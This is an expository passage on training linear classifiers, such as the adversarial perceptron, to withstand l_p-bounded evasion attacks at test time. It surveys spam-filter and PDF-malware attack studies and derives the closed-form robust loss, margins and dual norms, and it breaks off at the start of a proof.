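# The adversarial perceptron: learning linear classifiers that withstand l_p-bounded attacks at test time

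## Linear classifiers, the perceptron and attacks at test time

The adversarial perceptron is an algorithm for training linear classifiers that must still classify correctly when an attacker alters their inputs. It differs from the perceptron, one of the oldest learning algorithms, only in that it trains on examples it has first altered in the most harmful way an attacker could. For a linear classifier, one can calculate exactly how much damage an attacker can do with changes of a given size. This calculation is usually infeasible for deep neural networks, which is why the theory of robust learning is most complete for linear classifiers.

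### Linear classifiers

An input is a vector x of d numbers. In a spam filter, each coordinate might indicate whether a certain word occurs in the message; in an image, each might be the brightness of a pixel. A linear classifier has a weight vector w, also with d coordinates, and predicts the sign of the inner product ⟨w,x⟩ = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. Each label y is +1 or −1, so the prediction is correct exactly when y⟨w,x⟩ > 0. The decision boundary is the set of points where ⟨w,x⟩ = 0, which is a flat surface through the origin perpendicular to w.

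Kakade notes in *Mistake Bound Model, Halving Algorithm, Linear Classifiers, & Perceptron* that multiplying w by a positive constant changes no prediction. Since only the direction of w matters, a measure of how safely a point lies on its side of the boundary has to divide out the length of w, as y⟨w,x⟩/||w||₂ does. For a correctly classified point, this quantity is the Euclidean distance to the boundary. Its smallest value over a data set is the Euclidean margin of w on that data.

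Most classifiers in use have a boundary that does not pass through the origin. They predict the sign of ⟨w,x⟩ + b for some offset b, which is equivalent to comparing ⟨w,x⟩ with a threshold. The usual trick is to append a coordinate that always equals 1 to every input and let b be its weight, so that proofs don't have to treat b separately. One of the spam filters that Lowd and Meek studied in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* works this way, with an artificial feature that has the value one in every message. An attacker cannot change this coordinate because it is part of the classifier, so a formula for the attacker's power has to leave b out when it measures the size of w.

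### The perceptron

Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, was after a theory of the brain. The perceptron of that paper is a hypothetical nervous system in which sensory points feed randomly wired association cells. Activity raises the "value" of a cell, and in some versions the experimenter can raise or lower it by something like reward and punishment. The algorithm that carries the name today keeps very little of this:

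1. Start with w = 0.
2. Take the next example (x, y). If y⟨w,x⟩ > 0, leave w alone.
3. Otherwise replace w by w + yx, and go on to the next example.

The update raises the score of the misclassified example, since y⟨w + yx, x⟩ = y⟨w,x⟩ + ||x||₂². But the increase may be too small to correct the error, and the update can cause errors on examples that were classified correctly before, so it is not obvious that the updates ever stop. Novikoff (1963), in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, recalls that early proofs of the convergence theorem were so unclear that they left "reasonable men" in doubt about whether it was true. Novikoff's own proof takes about a page. Mohri and Rostamizadeh, in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*, state a sharper, quantitative form of the theorem, given here in slightly different notation. Suppose every input has length at most R, and some unit vector u satisfies y⟨u,x⟩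 ≥ γ > 0 on every example, so that u separates the data with Euclidean margin γ. Then the perceptron makes at most (R/γ)² updates, regardless of the length or order of the sequence of examples.

The proof follows two quantities. Each update adds y⟨u,x⟩ ≥ γ to ⟨w,u⟩, so after M updates ⟨w,u⟩ ≥ Mγ. Each update also changes the squared length of w by 2y⟨w,x⟩ + ||x||₂², and here the first term is never positive, because the algorithm only updates on mistakes; hence ||w||₂² ≤ MR². Since u has length 1, ⟨w,u⟩ cannot exceed ||w||₂, and the two lines together give

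Mγ ≤ ⟨w,u⟩ ≤ ||w||₂ ≤ R√M, hence M ≤ (R/γ)².

In words, w has to travel steadily in the direction of u, and it cannot get long fast enough to do so for ever.

With inputs of length at most 10 and a margin of 1, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes. If the margin is 0.1, the bound rises to 10,000. The bound does not depend on the dimension d, so it is the same for a hundred features as for a million if the maximum input length R and the margin γ are unchanged. Kakade contrasts this with a cruder method, majority voting over a fine grid of candidate weight vectors, which is impractically slow and has a mistake bound that grows with d.

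The theorem applies only to separable data. Mohri and Rostamizadeh prove versions without that assumption, in which the bound grows with the total amount by which the best available w falls short of the margin. The theorem also doesn't guarantee the quality of the final w, only a bound on the number of mistakes. The perceptron stops changing as soon as every example is on the right side of the boundary, even if some are very close to it.

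### Evasion and poisoning

An evasion attack changes an input x at test time so that a trained classifier, whose weights w stay fixed, misclassifies it. A poisoning attack instead adds or alters training data, which changes w. In their survey *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) also distinguish the two by which data the attacker can influence.

Both kinds of attack can be used against spam filters. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues poisoned SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter, by sending it messages that contained an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. When the filter's owner correctly labels these messages as spam and retrains the filter, ordinary words get higher spam scores and legitimate mail starts to disappear from the inbox. Controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless to most users, though the attack messages were so long that they made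 up far more than 1% of the words. In an evasion attack, the spammer rewrites the spam and leaves the filter unchanged.

The distinction is easy to lose later on because the adversarial perceptron also trains on altered examples. The learner alters these examples itself, starting from clean data. All the attacks discussed below are evasion attacks.

### Spam filters and PDF malware

Biggio and Roli trace the study of adversarial inputs to work on linear spam filters in 2004, and object that many papers date it to 2014, when researchers showed that imperceptible changes to an image could fool deep networks. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a spammer and naive Bayes, a classifier that adds one log-odds score per feature and compares the sum with a threshold, which makes it linear in those scores. The spammer knows the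 filter completely and loses some utility with each change to a message. It looks for the set of changes that gets the message below the threshold with the smallest loss, and gives up if that loss exceeds the value of a delivered message.

Real attackers may not know the weights. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) considers an attacker who can only submit messages and see how the classifier labels them. Hiding the weights hardly helps to defend a linear classifier with continuous features, because a modest number of queries is enough to estimate them all to any desired accuracy. The attacker's cost is a weighted sum of the absolute changes to the features, so the best attack changes only the feature with the largest classifier weight per unit of cost.

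The same two researchers tested this in practice by studying good word attacks, in which the spammer adds words typical of legitimate mail. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum-entropy filter (a form of logistic regression, also linear) on half a million labelled Hotmail messages with just under 290,000 features. Adding 150 words or fewer, chosen without any feedback from the filter, got half of the blocked spam past either one. When the spammer could send test queries, 30 words were enough. Words picked at random from a dictionary made a message look *more* like spam, presumably because spammers had already been padding their mail with random words. The maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam on unaltered mail, but its most negative weight was almost five times as large, which helps a spammer because adding a single word with such a weight greatly lowers a message's spam score.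 The exact word counts are now mostly of historical interest, since the filters date from 2004 and ran at a high false-positive rate of 10%, and frequent retraining helped in preliminary tests. The finding that a filter can be more accurate on ordinary mail without being more resistant to attack has held up much better.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) put the attack in the form that later work adopted. The classifier gives each input x a score g(x), which is positive for malicious inputs. Starting from a malicious x, the attacker looks for the input with the lowest score within a distance d_max of x. The attacker minimizes the score rather than just crossing the boundary because a small shift of the threshold would undo an attack that barely crosses it. For a general classifier, the attacker searches by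 gradient descent, moving the input step by step in the direction that lowers g fastest.

Their main test was malware in PDF files. They represented each file by how often each of about 100 keywords occurs in it, and used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, split in half for training and testing. Removing content from a PDF tends to break it, while adding content is easy, so they let the attacker only increase the counts, which makes d_max the number of keywords added. With the detector set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files, a linear support vector machine (a linear classifier trained for a large margin) missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. Changing the strength of its regularization made no difference. The gradient of a linear score is w at every point, so gradient descent kept adding the same keyword, usually /Linearized, until its count reached the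 permitted maximum of 100, and then moved on to the next best keyword.

Neural networks held up better against the plain attack, but this is weak evidence that they were safer, because the descent got stuck where their scores were nearly flat. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the search towards typical harmless files, many more attacks succeeded. A failed attack may only show that the attacker searched badly. This doubt does not arise with a linear classifier and an attacker limited only by a distance budget, because one can write down the best possible attack.

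Biggio and colleagues tested attackers with perfect and with limited knowledge. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the features, the type of classifier and the trained weights. One with limited knowledge has only the features and the type, and must train a substitute classifier on their own data. Attacks using a substitute trained on just 100 files, labelled by querying the real detector, were only slightly less effective. The theory of the adversarial perceptron assumes perfect knowledge. Few real attackers have it, but a classifier that withstands every change within the budget also withstands attackers who know less, and the 100-file result suggests that secrecy would have added little protection.

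### Measuring the size of a change

Everything now depends on what counts as a small change. Write δ for the change, so that the attacker turns x into x + δ. The l_p norm of δ, for a number p of at least 1, is

||δ||_p = (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p).

The most commonly used norms are l_1, l_2 and l_∞. The l_1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the l_2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the l_∞ norm (the limit as p grows) is the largest absolute change in any one coordinate. For δ = (3, −4, 0), they are 7, 5 and 4. The number of keywords added to a PDF is an l_1 measurement, while a limit on how much any single pixel may change is an l_∞ bound.

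The attacker's budget ε is the largest l_p norm that δ may have, and the inputs the attacker can reach from x form the perturbation ball of x. In the plane, the l_1 ball is a square standing on its corner, the l_2 ball is a disc, and the l_∞ ball is a square with its sides parallel to the axes. In three dimensions they are an octahedron, a round ball and a cube. For equal ε, the l_1 ball lies inside the l_2 ball and the l_2 ball inside the l_∞ ball, and the differences are large in high dimension. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of the handwritten digits on which Biggio and colleagues first tried their attack, an l_∞ budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change all 784 pixels by 0.1 each. That change has l_2 norm 2.8 and l_1 norm 78.4, so a budget can be interpreted only when its norm is known.

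The changes a real attacker can make rarely form exactly an l_p ball. The PDF attacker could add keywords but not remove them, so it could reach only part of the l_1 ball. A guarantee for the whole ball still covers that attacker, though it may require more of the classifier than is needed to withstand the attack.

### The dual exponent and Hölder's inequality

Adding δ to the input changes the score of a linear classifier by ⟨w,δ⟩. How large can this be when the attacker controls only the size of δ? The answer involves a second norm. Each p has a dual exponent q, defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1: p = 2 goes with q = 2, p = 1 with q = ∞, and p = ∞ with q = 1. Hölder's inequality then states that

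|⟨w,δ⟩| ≤ ||w||_q · ||δ||_p.

For p = 2 this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which the perceptron proof used in the form ⟨w,u⟩ ≤ ||w||₂. For w = (1, −2, 2) and the same δ = (3, −4, 0) as before, the inner product is 3 + 8 + 0 = 11, and the inequality gives a different upper bound for each norm.

| p | ||δ||_p | q | ||w||_q | Ceiling on ⟨w,δ⟩ | A change of the same l_p norm that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
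| 1 | 7 | ∞ | 2 | 14 | (0, −7, 0) |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 15 | (5/3, −10/3, 10/3) |
| ∞ | 4 | 1 | 5 | 20 | (4, −4, 4) |

The last column matters most for the attacker. For every w, some change of the given size attains the ceiling, and reversing its signs lowers the score by the same amount. The shape of the best change depends on p. Under an l_1 budget, it goes entirely into one coordinate where w is largest in absolute value, which is why the attack on the PDF detector kept adding one keyword. Under an l_2 budget, it points along w. Under an l_∞ budget, every coordinate with a nonzero weight moves by the full amount, in a direction that depends only on the weight's sign.

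### From points to regions

Without an attacker, a classifier does its job on an example if y⟨w,x⟩ > 0. With one, it has to satisfy

y⟨w, x + δ⟩ > 0 for every δ with ||δ||_p ≤ ε,

so it must be right on the whole perturbation ball and no longer only at its centre. (The loss that measures failure on this stricter test is the robust loss.) Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, have a helpful way of picturing the new task. The learner still receives clean training data, but wherever the classifier gives both answers within reach of an input, they replace its output there by a special symbol that counts as wrong whatever the true label. For a linear classifier those inputs fill a band along the decision boundary, and the learner has to find a w whose band stays clear of the data.

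The ordinary perceptron is not designed to withstand attacks at test time. If it is trained on the example (1, 0) with label +1 and then (−0.01, −1) with label −1, it updates once, to w = (1, 0). This vector also classifies the second example correctly, so the perceptron makes no further updates. An attacker can flip the prediction on the second example by adding 0.02 to its first coordinate, a change of size 0.02 in every l_p norm. The weight vector (1, 1) classifies the same two examples correctly and withstands every Euclidean change of length up to 0.7.

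## Why the robust loss is a worst case over a ball, and what it equals for a linear classifier

An evasion attacker changes inputs that the learner has not seen yet, never the training data. The test that (1, 0) failed and (1, 1) passed used perturbation balls around two training examples as stand-ins for those inputs.

### From fresh inputs to training points

What the learner wants to keep small is the robust risk. This is the probability, over a fresh example (x, y), that some change within the budget makes the classifier wrong:

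Pr[ y⟨w, x + δ⟩ ≤ 0 for some δ with ||δ||_p ≤ ε ].

The order of events matters here. A clean example arrives first, and the attacker then looks at it, and at w, and picks the most harmful δ. So the worst case applies to each input separately, and the averaging over inputs comes afterwards. The learner can't compute this average because it doesn't know the distribution of inputs, but the training set is a sample from that distribution. The common approach, as Montasser (2023) describes it in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, is to choose the classifier with the smallest average worst-case loss on the training examples:

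(1/n) Σᵢ max over ||δ||_p ≤ ε of loss(w, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ).

Each term simulates what the attacker would do to an input like xᵢ. The balls don't have to cover the test inputs. In high dimension, a new input usually lies much further than ε from every training point.

A small average robust loss on the training set is useful only if the average is also small on new inputs. The usual justification is uniform convergence, which means that with enough data, the training average is close to the true average for every classifier in the class simultaneously. Montasser shows that this can fail under attack. For some classes that are easy to learn without an attacker, no procedure that picks its classifier from the class learns robustly, however much data it gets. Cullina and colleagues proved that linear classifiers facing l_p attacks do not have this problem.

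### The closed form

Consider a loss of the form f(−y⟨w,x⟩), where f is increasing, so that the loss falls as the example moves further onto its correct side. The logistic loss has f(u) = ln(1 + e^u), the hinge loss of support vector machines has f(u) = max(0, 1 + u), and the perceptron corresponds to f(u) = max(0, u). The robust loss follows in four steps:

1. The change δ turns the argument of f into −y⟨w,x⟩ − y⟨w,δ⟩. The attacker controls only the second part.
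2. Since f is increasing, the largest loss comes from the largest value of −y⟨w,δ⟩, whatever the shape of f.
3. By Hölder's inequality, −y⟨w,δ⟩ ≤ ||w||_q ||δ||_p ≤ ε||w||_q.
4. Some δ within the budget attains this ceiling.

Hence

max over ||δ||_p ≤ ε of f(−y⟨w, x + δ⟩) = f(−y⟨w,x⟩ + ε||w||_q).

The worst case over infinitely many possible attacks reduces to one extra term. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) proves the formula for Euclidean attacks. *Consistent Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Dohmatob, 2024) does the same calculation for an arbitrary norm, replacing ||w||_q with the dual norm of w, which is the largest inner product of w with any vector of size 1.

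Step 4 relies on the best changes described earlier, now with their signs chosen to lower y⟨w,x⟩:

- p = 1: δ_k = −yε·sign(w_k) for one coordinate k where |w_k| is largest, and 0 elsewhere.
- p = 2: δ = −yε·w/||w||₂.
- p = ∞: δ_j = −yε·sign(w_j) for every j.

For p strictly between 1 and ∞, the best change is δ_j = −yε·sign(w_j)·(|w_j|/||w||_q)^(q−1). As p grows, the exponent q − 1 shrinks towards 0 and the attack spreads more evenly over the coordinates.

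None of these formulas depends on the input x, a property specific to linear scores. An attacker who knows w and the label can therefore apply the same change to every input of a class, and gains nothing by looking at the individual input.

For a numerical example, take w = (1, −2, 2) again, and let x = (0, 1, 2) have the label +1. The clean score is 0 − 2 + 4 = 2. With a budget of ε = 0.5, the attacks do the following damage:

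| Attack | Best change | Score afterwards | Logistic loss | Budget needed to reach the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 2 | 0.127 | – |
| p = 1 | (0, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.313 | 1 |
| p = 2 | (−1/6, 1/3, −1/3) | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.67 |
| p = ∞ | (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.4 |

Only the l_∞ attack flips the prediction. In the first attack, the second and third weights tie for largest, so (0, 0, −0.5) works equally well.

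### Exponents below 1, and limits on the number of changes

The formula for ||δ||_p still makes sense for p between 0 and 1, but it no longer defines a norm because the triangle inequality fails. The resulting "balls" are star-shaped, with spikes along the axes. Analyzing attacks on linear classifiers within these balls doesn't require a separate theory.

If p < 1 and a change δ has ||δ||_p = 1, then every |δ_j| is at most 1, so |δ_j| ≤ |δ_j|^p, and summing over the coordinates gives ||δ||₁ ≤ 1. By scaling, the ball of size ε for p < 1 lies inside the l_1 ball of size ε, so the attacker can do no better than under an l_1 constraint. But the best l_1 attack changes only one coordinate, and such a change has the same size for every p, so it also lies in the smaller ball. The worst case is therefore again f(−y⟨w,x⟩ + ε||w||_∞).

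When p = 0, the budget is the number k of coordinates that the attacker may change, by any amount. If inputs can take any real value, k = 1 is enough to defeat every linear classifier with a nonzero weight, since one coordinate can move far enough to outweigh the rest. The problem is only interesting when the coordinates have a limited range. Suppose each one records whether a word is present. Adding word j changes the score by w_j and removing it changes the score by −w_j, so the attacker chooses the k most harmful flips available. The worst case is still easy to compute, but it now depends on x, because the attacker can't add a word that the message already contains. If instead each chosen coordinate may shift by at most c in either direction, the largest possible drop in the score is c times the sum of the k largest |w_j|, which ranges from c||w||_∞ at k = 1 to c||w||₁ at k = d.

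Attacks that limit how many coordinates they change also threaten nonlinear classifiers. In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) construct a polynomial-time attack on any classifier with some constant error rate, assuming the input coordinates are independent. The attack changes on the order of √d coordinates and causes an error on almost every input.

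### Robust error is margin error

The same algebra settles how often an attack succeeds. Scale w so that ||w||_q = 1, which changes no prediction. The lowest value of y⟨w, x + δ⟩ in the ball is then y⟨w,x⟩ − ε, and the attacker can reach it. So the ball contains a misclassified point exactly when y⟨w,x⟩ ≤ ε. Undoing the scaling gives

robust risk of w = Pr[ y⟨w,x⟩/||w||_q ≤ ε ].

The right-hand side is the margin error at ε, which is the probability that w misclassifies an example or classifies it correctly with a margin of at most ε. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020) state this equivalence in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* and build their algorithms on it, because it means any method for learning with a margin can be used to learn robustly.

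Their version treats ties a little differently, counting a score of exactly 0 as a positive prediction. A positive example at distance exactly ε from the boundary therefore stays correctly classified under attack, while a negative one can be misclassified. They define the margin error as the probability that the sign of ⟨w,x⟩ − yε differs from y, for w with ||w||_q = 1. For y = +1, the robust loss and the margin error both count the example as a mistake when ⟨w,x⟩ < ε. For y = −1, both do so when −⟨w,x⟩ ≤ ε. The equivalence therefore holds even for ties.

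Measuring robustness therefore takes little computation. Computing y⟨w,x⟩/||w||_q for each test example and sorting the results gives the error rate under every budget. Against an l_∞ attacker, the weight vector (1, 1) from the earlier example has margins of 0.5 and 0.505 on the two training points, so it withstands every budget below 0.5. The perceptron's choice, (1, 0), has margins of 1 and 0.01. A weight vector's smallest margin on the training points is its l_p margin. The largest l_p margin that any w can achieve is the attainable margin γ_p, which limits the budgets that a linear classifier can withstand.

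### Convexity, and what it does not buy

For any fixed change δ, f(−y⟨w, x + δ⟩) is convex in w if f is convex, because its argument is linear in w. The robust loss is the maximum of these functions over all δ in the ball, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. Descent methods therefore can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, which is a serious worry for deep networks.

But the minimizer of a convex robust loss need not be the classifier with the smallest robust error. Without an attacker, the usual convex losses are consistent, meaning that minimizing the loss also minimizes the error rate. Dohmatob, relying on a 2020 result by Bao and colleagues, points out that no convex loss is consistent for the robust error of linear classifiers, because the error count jumps at margin ε instead of at 0. Robustly separable data are an exception. For other data, Dohmatob replaces the jump with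 a steep smooth slope, which makes the loss nonconvex. The optimizer is then guaranteed only to reach a stationary point, though in all of Dohmatob's experiments that point was also the global optimum.

### Danskin's theorem

Gradient descent on the robust loss requires the gradient of a maximum. Danskin's theorem gives this gradient without differentiating the attack, even though the worst change δ* depends on w. Let g(w, δ) be the loss under the change δ, smooth in w, with δ ranging over a closed and bounded set such as the perturbation ball. If only one δ* attains the maximum at w, the gradient of the maximum is the gradient of g(w, δ*) with δ* held constant. This holds because δ* already maximizes the loss, so adjusting it slightly within the ball cannot raise the loss to first order.

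If several changes to the input tie for the highest loss, each gives a subgradient, which is the slope of a flat surface that touches the convex loss from below. Any weighted average of these subgradients is also a subgradient, and descent can use any of them.

For a Euclidean attack and w ≠ 0, write u = −y⟨w,x⟩ + ε||w||₂. The recipe gives

gradient = f′(u)·(−yx + εw/||w||₂),

and differentiating the closed form directly gives the same thing. (In the main text of Charles and colleagues, the factor ε is missing from this expression; their appendix has it.) The bracket equals −y(x + δ*), so a gradient step on the robust loss is an ordinary gradient step on the attacked example. With f(u) = max(0, u) and a step size of 1, this is the update of the adversarial perceptron: whenever y⟨w,x⟩ ≤ ε||w||₂, replace w by w + yx − εw/||w||₂.

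For p = 2, the strongest attack is unique unless w = 0, in which case all directions are equally good. For p = 1, several attacks tie whenever two weights share the largest absolute value, and for p = ∞, they tie whenever some weight is zero.

Charles and colleagues note that earlier work used the theorem to justify adversarial training of deep networks. The justification is weaker there because the theorem requires a true maximizer, and an attack on a deep network generally finds only an approximate one.

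### Robustness as regularization

The term ε||w||_q looks like a regularization penalty, which learners commonly add to the training loss to keep the weights small and avoid overfitting. The resemblance is real, but it is easy to take too far. With the hinge loss, the two objectives are

- penalty inside: Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ⟨w,xᵢ⟩ + ε||w||_q),
- penalty outside: λ||w||_q + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ⟨w,xᵢ⟩).

The second is a version of the ordinary support vector machine. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that it is also a worst case, but against an attacker who has one budget λ for the whole training set, so that Σᵢ||δᵢ||_p ≤ λ. The theorem applies when no linear classifier separates the data.

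The hinge loss rises by at most one unit for each unit the score falls, so δᵢ adds at most ||w||_q||δᵢ||_p to the loss of example i, and the whole attack adds at most λ||w||_q. The attacker can reach this bound by using the entire budget on one misclassified example, where the loss already rises as the score falls. Non-separable data always contain such an example. The worst case is therefore the same whether the attacker may divide the budget or must concentrate it on one example. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) remarks that this gives a new interpretation of the support vector machine's tuning parameter λ as the total disturbance that the learner prepares for.

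When each example has its own budget, the penalty stays inside the hinge loss, so it applies only to examples whose attacked score is below 1. It therefore shrinks the weights in proportion to ε times the number of such examples, which changes during training. If all n examples score below 1 under attack, the penalty matches an outside one with λ = nε. If some w robustly separates the data, scaling it up brings the robust hinge loss to exactly zero. The loss then no longer favors smaller weights, whereas an outside penalty always does.

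Xu and colleagues consider separate budgets too pessimistic because they allow the worst disturbance to hit every sample at once. This objection makes sense for their purpose, which is to explain why regularized classifiers generalize. They treat the test samples as a disturbed copy of the training samples and bound the total disturbance. But a spammer who alters one message does not use up the budget for the next. Separate budgets are therefore the right model for evasion attacks, and an ordinary penalty gives no guarantee at a chosen ε.

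The penalty must also use the norm dual to the attack's norm. Standard support vector machines penalize the Euclidean norm of w, which matches a Euclidean attack. An attacker who adds keywords to a PDF has an l_1 budget, and the matching penalty is the largest absolute weight in w. This mismatch may partly explain why regularization strength made no difference to the PDF detector that Biggio and colleagues attacked.

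### When the true label changes inside the ball

The robust loss counts an attack as successful if the classifier's answer at x + δ differs from the label of x. This assumes that x + δ has the same true label as x, which is safe for a photograph with imperceptible noise. But if x is close to the true dividing line, x + δ may fall on the other side, and the loss then penalizes a classifier for labeling it correctly.

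In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) grouped the definitions in use by what each compares the classifier's output at x + δ with. Here h is the classifier and c is the true labelling.

| Definition | The attack succeeds if | What one must know to check it | Can the true rule itself have positive risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted instance (the one used so far) | h(x + δ) ≠ c(x) | the label of x | yes |
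| Prediction change | h(x + δ) ≠ h(x) | only the classifier | yes |
| Error region | h(x + δ) ≠ c(x + δ) | the true labels throughout the ball | no |

If the true label is constant in the ball, the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree. If h is also correct on clean inputs, the prediction-change definition agrees with them too. For a linear classifier, the prediction-change risk is Pr[ |⟨w,x⟩|/||w||_q ≤ ε ], which leaves out misclassified examples more than ε from the decision boundary. A constant classifier has zero prediction-change risk, so this definition is of little use without a separate check on accuracy.

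Under the standard definition, the true rule can have a higher robust risk than a constant classifier. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) gives an example in which inputs are made of random bits and an attacker may flip one of them. Suppose the true label is positive exactly when the first two bits are both 1, a rule that a linear classifier with a threshold can express. One flip can change the true label whenever at least one of these two bits is 1, so the true rule has a robust risk of 3/4. The rule "always negative" has a robust risk of 1/4, so a learner that minimizes robust risk would choose it over the true rule. Once the budget covers the whole space, this happens for every problem, because only a constant function gives the same answer everywhere.

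The error-region definition avoids this, since the true rule always has zero risk under it. But a training set is no longer enough to evaluate the loss, which also depends on the true labels of unlabelled points. In Gourdeau's example, the first two bits are always equal in the data and the true label is either the first bit or the second, so no amount of data reveals which. When the attacker flips one of the two bits, the two candidate rules disagree, and any classifier the learner has chosen has an error-region risk of at least 1/2 for one of them. Gourdeau extends the argument to every class of rules that is not trivially small, so learning these classes robustly in this sense requires assumptions about the distribution or extra access to the true labels. By contrast, Montasser and colleagues obtained guarantees for arbitrary distributions under the standard definition.

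The error-region definition also yields limits on robustness that hold for every classifier. Diochnos and colleagues show that when inputs are uniformly random strings of d bits, an attacker who flips about 1.17√d bits can raise any classifier's error rate from 1% to 50%. For d = 10,000, that is 117 bits, or just over 1% of the input. They stress that such results do not cover the distributions that produce images or voices.

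The appropriate definition depends on the data. Gourdeau gives the example of boats and dogs in the CIFAR-10 image collection, which are far enough apart that the standard definition is harmless. In the MNIST collection, however, a handwritten 3 can easily become an 8. If the true rule is a linear classifier that separates the data robustly at budget ε, no ball crosses the true boundary, so the conflict disappears.

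### Attacks that leave the true score unchanged

One can also keep the standard definition and restrict the attacker. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, do this for a true linear rule with weights w* and a learned one with weights w. They call an attack δ consistent if it flips the learned classifier's prediction without changing the true score ⟨w*,x⟩, so ⟨w*,δ⟩ = 0.

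The closed form survives with one alteration. Because ⟨w*,δ⟩ = 0, subtracting any multiple νw* from w leaves ⟨w,δ⟩ unchanged, and Hölder's inequality applies to w − νw* for every ν. The smallest of the resulting ceilings is the true maximum, so a consistent attack on x exists exactly when

ε · min over ν of ||w − νw*||_q ≥ |⟨w,x⟩|.

A consistent attacker can exploit only the part of w that no multiple of w* accounts for. For p = 2, this is the component of w perpendicular to w*. Suppose the true weights in the earlier numerical example are w* = (0, −1, 1). Subtracting 2w* from w = (1, −2, 2) leaves (1, 0, 0), so the learned classifier's only fault is that it uses the first coordinate. The consistent attacker has to push that coordinate from 0 to −2, which takes a budget of 2 in every norm, while the unrestricted attacker needed only 1, 0.67 or 0.4, depending on the norm.

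Vilucchio and colleagues calculate how common such attacks are for Gaussian inputs. A consistent attack exists with probability 2Φ(εD/σ) − 1, where D is the minimum in the condition above, σ is the standard deviation of the learned score, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Suppose the inputs have d = 10,000 independent coordinates, scaled so that their length is about 1, and the Euclidean budget is 0.01. A consistent attack then exists for 61% of inputs if w lies at 60 degrees to w*, and for 14% if the angle is 10 degrees. For any fixed budget with p > 1 and a typical learned vector that is not perfectly aligned with w*, the probability tends to 1 as the dimension grows.

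They then calculate what happens when w is trained, with or without simulated attacks, on n examples in d dimensions, with n and d growing in a fixed ratio. More data per dimension reduces both the ordinary robust error and the error from consistent attacks. The error from consistent attacks falls faster, but it does not reach zero, because in their setting even the best possible estimator is imperfectly aligned with w* at any finite ratio. Simulations with d = 500 closely match the formulas.

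A second model examines the effect of giving the learner more features than it needs. The true rule acts on hidden variables, which the attacker perturbs, and the learner sees only noisy features computed from them. Over the range plotted, adding features lowers the total error under consistent attacks but slightly raises the share of inputs that the classifier gets right before the attack and wrong after it. Both trends reverse with extremely many features. A small two-layer network trained on the same kind of data behaved in qualitatively the same way, but the theory assumes Gaussian data and does not cover networks that learn their own features.

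Keeping the true score fixed is a stricter condition than keeping the true label. In the numerical example, the l_∞ change (−0.45, 0.45, −0.45) takes the learned score from 2 to −0.25 and the true score from 1 to 0.1. The true label is still positive and the classifier is wrong, but this attack does not count as consistent because the true score changes. As Vilucchio and colleagues acknowledge, their measure is therefore a lower bound on the error from attacks that preserve the label, and the ordinary robust error is an upper bound.

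## How the attack norm sets the largest attainable margin

If the budget is small enough, some linear classifier withstands every attack on the training points. The limit is the attainable margin,

γ_p = max over ||w||_q ≤ 1 of minᵢ yᵢ⟨w,xᵢ⟩.

For separable data this is positive, and the best w has ||w||_q = 1, since a shorter one could be scaled up to a higher score. If no linear classifier separates the data, the maximum is 0. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) describe the threshold from the attacker's side in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*. When ε < γ_p, the training set stays linearly separable however the attacker moves its points. When ε > γ_p, the attacker can move them so that no linear classifier separates them. (Their paper swaps the letters p and q.)

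### The distance from a point to a hyperplane

The definition relies on y⟨w,x⟩/||w||_q being a distance. By the closed form for the best attack, the smallest change that brings x to the decision boundary has l_p norm |⟨w,x⟩|/||w||_q, which is therefore the l_p distance from x to the boundary. An offset b changes only the numerator, to |⟨w,x⟩ + b|.

Mangasarian (1997) derived the nearest boundary point for an arbitrary norm in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, and used it to look for the plane with the smallest total distance to the points it misclassifies. That problem is much harder than computing γ_p. Maximizing the margin is a convex problem (a linear program for p = 1 and p = ∞), because the smallest score minᵢ yᵢ⟨w,xᵢ⟩ is a concave function of w and the ball ||w||_q ≤ 1 is convex. But w = 0 would make Mangasarian's total distance zero, so w must be restricted to the surface ||w||_q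 = 1, which is not convex. For p = 1 this surface consists of the 2d flat faces of a cube, so the problem can be solved with 2d linear programs, one per face. For every other p, Mangasarian shows that a related decision problem is NP-complete.

### The dual formula

Write zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ. This reflects the negative examples through the origin, so w classifies the whole data set correctly exactly when ⟨w,zᵢ⟩ > 0 for every i. The convex hull of these points consists of all their weighted averages v = Σᵢ λᵢzᵢ, with weights λᵢ ≥ 0 that sum to 1. For separable data, the attainable margin is the l_p distance from the origin to this hull:

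γ_p = min over v in the hull of ||v||_p.

The proof takes three steps:

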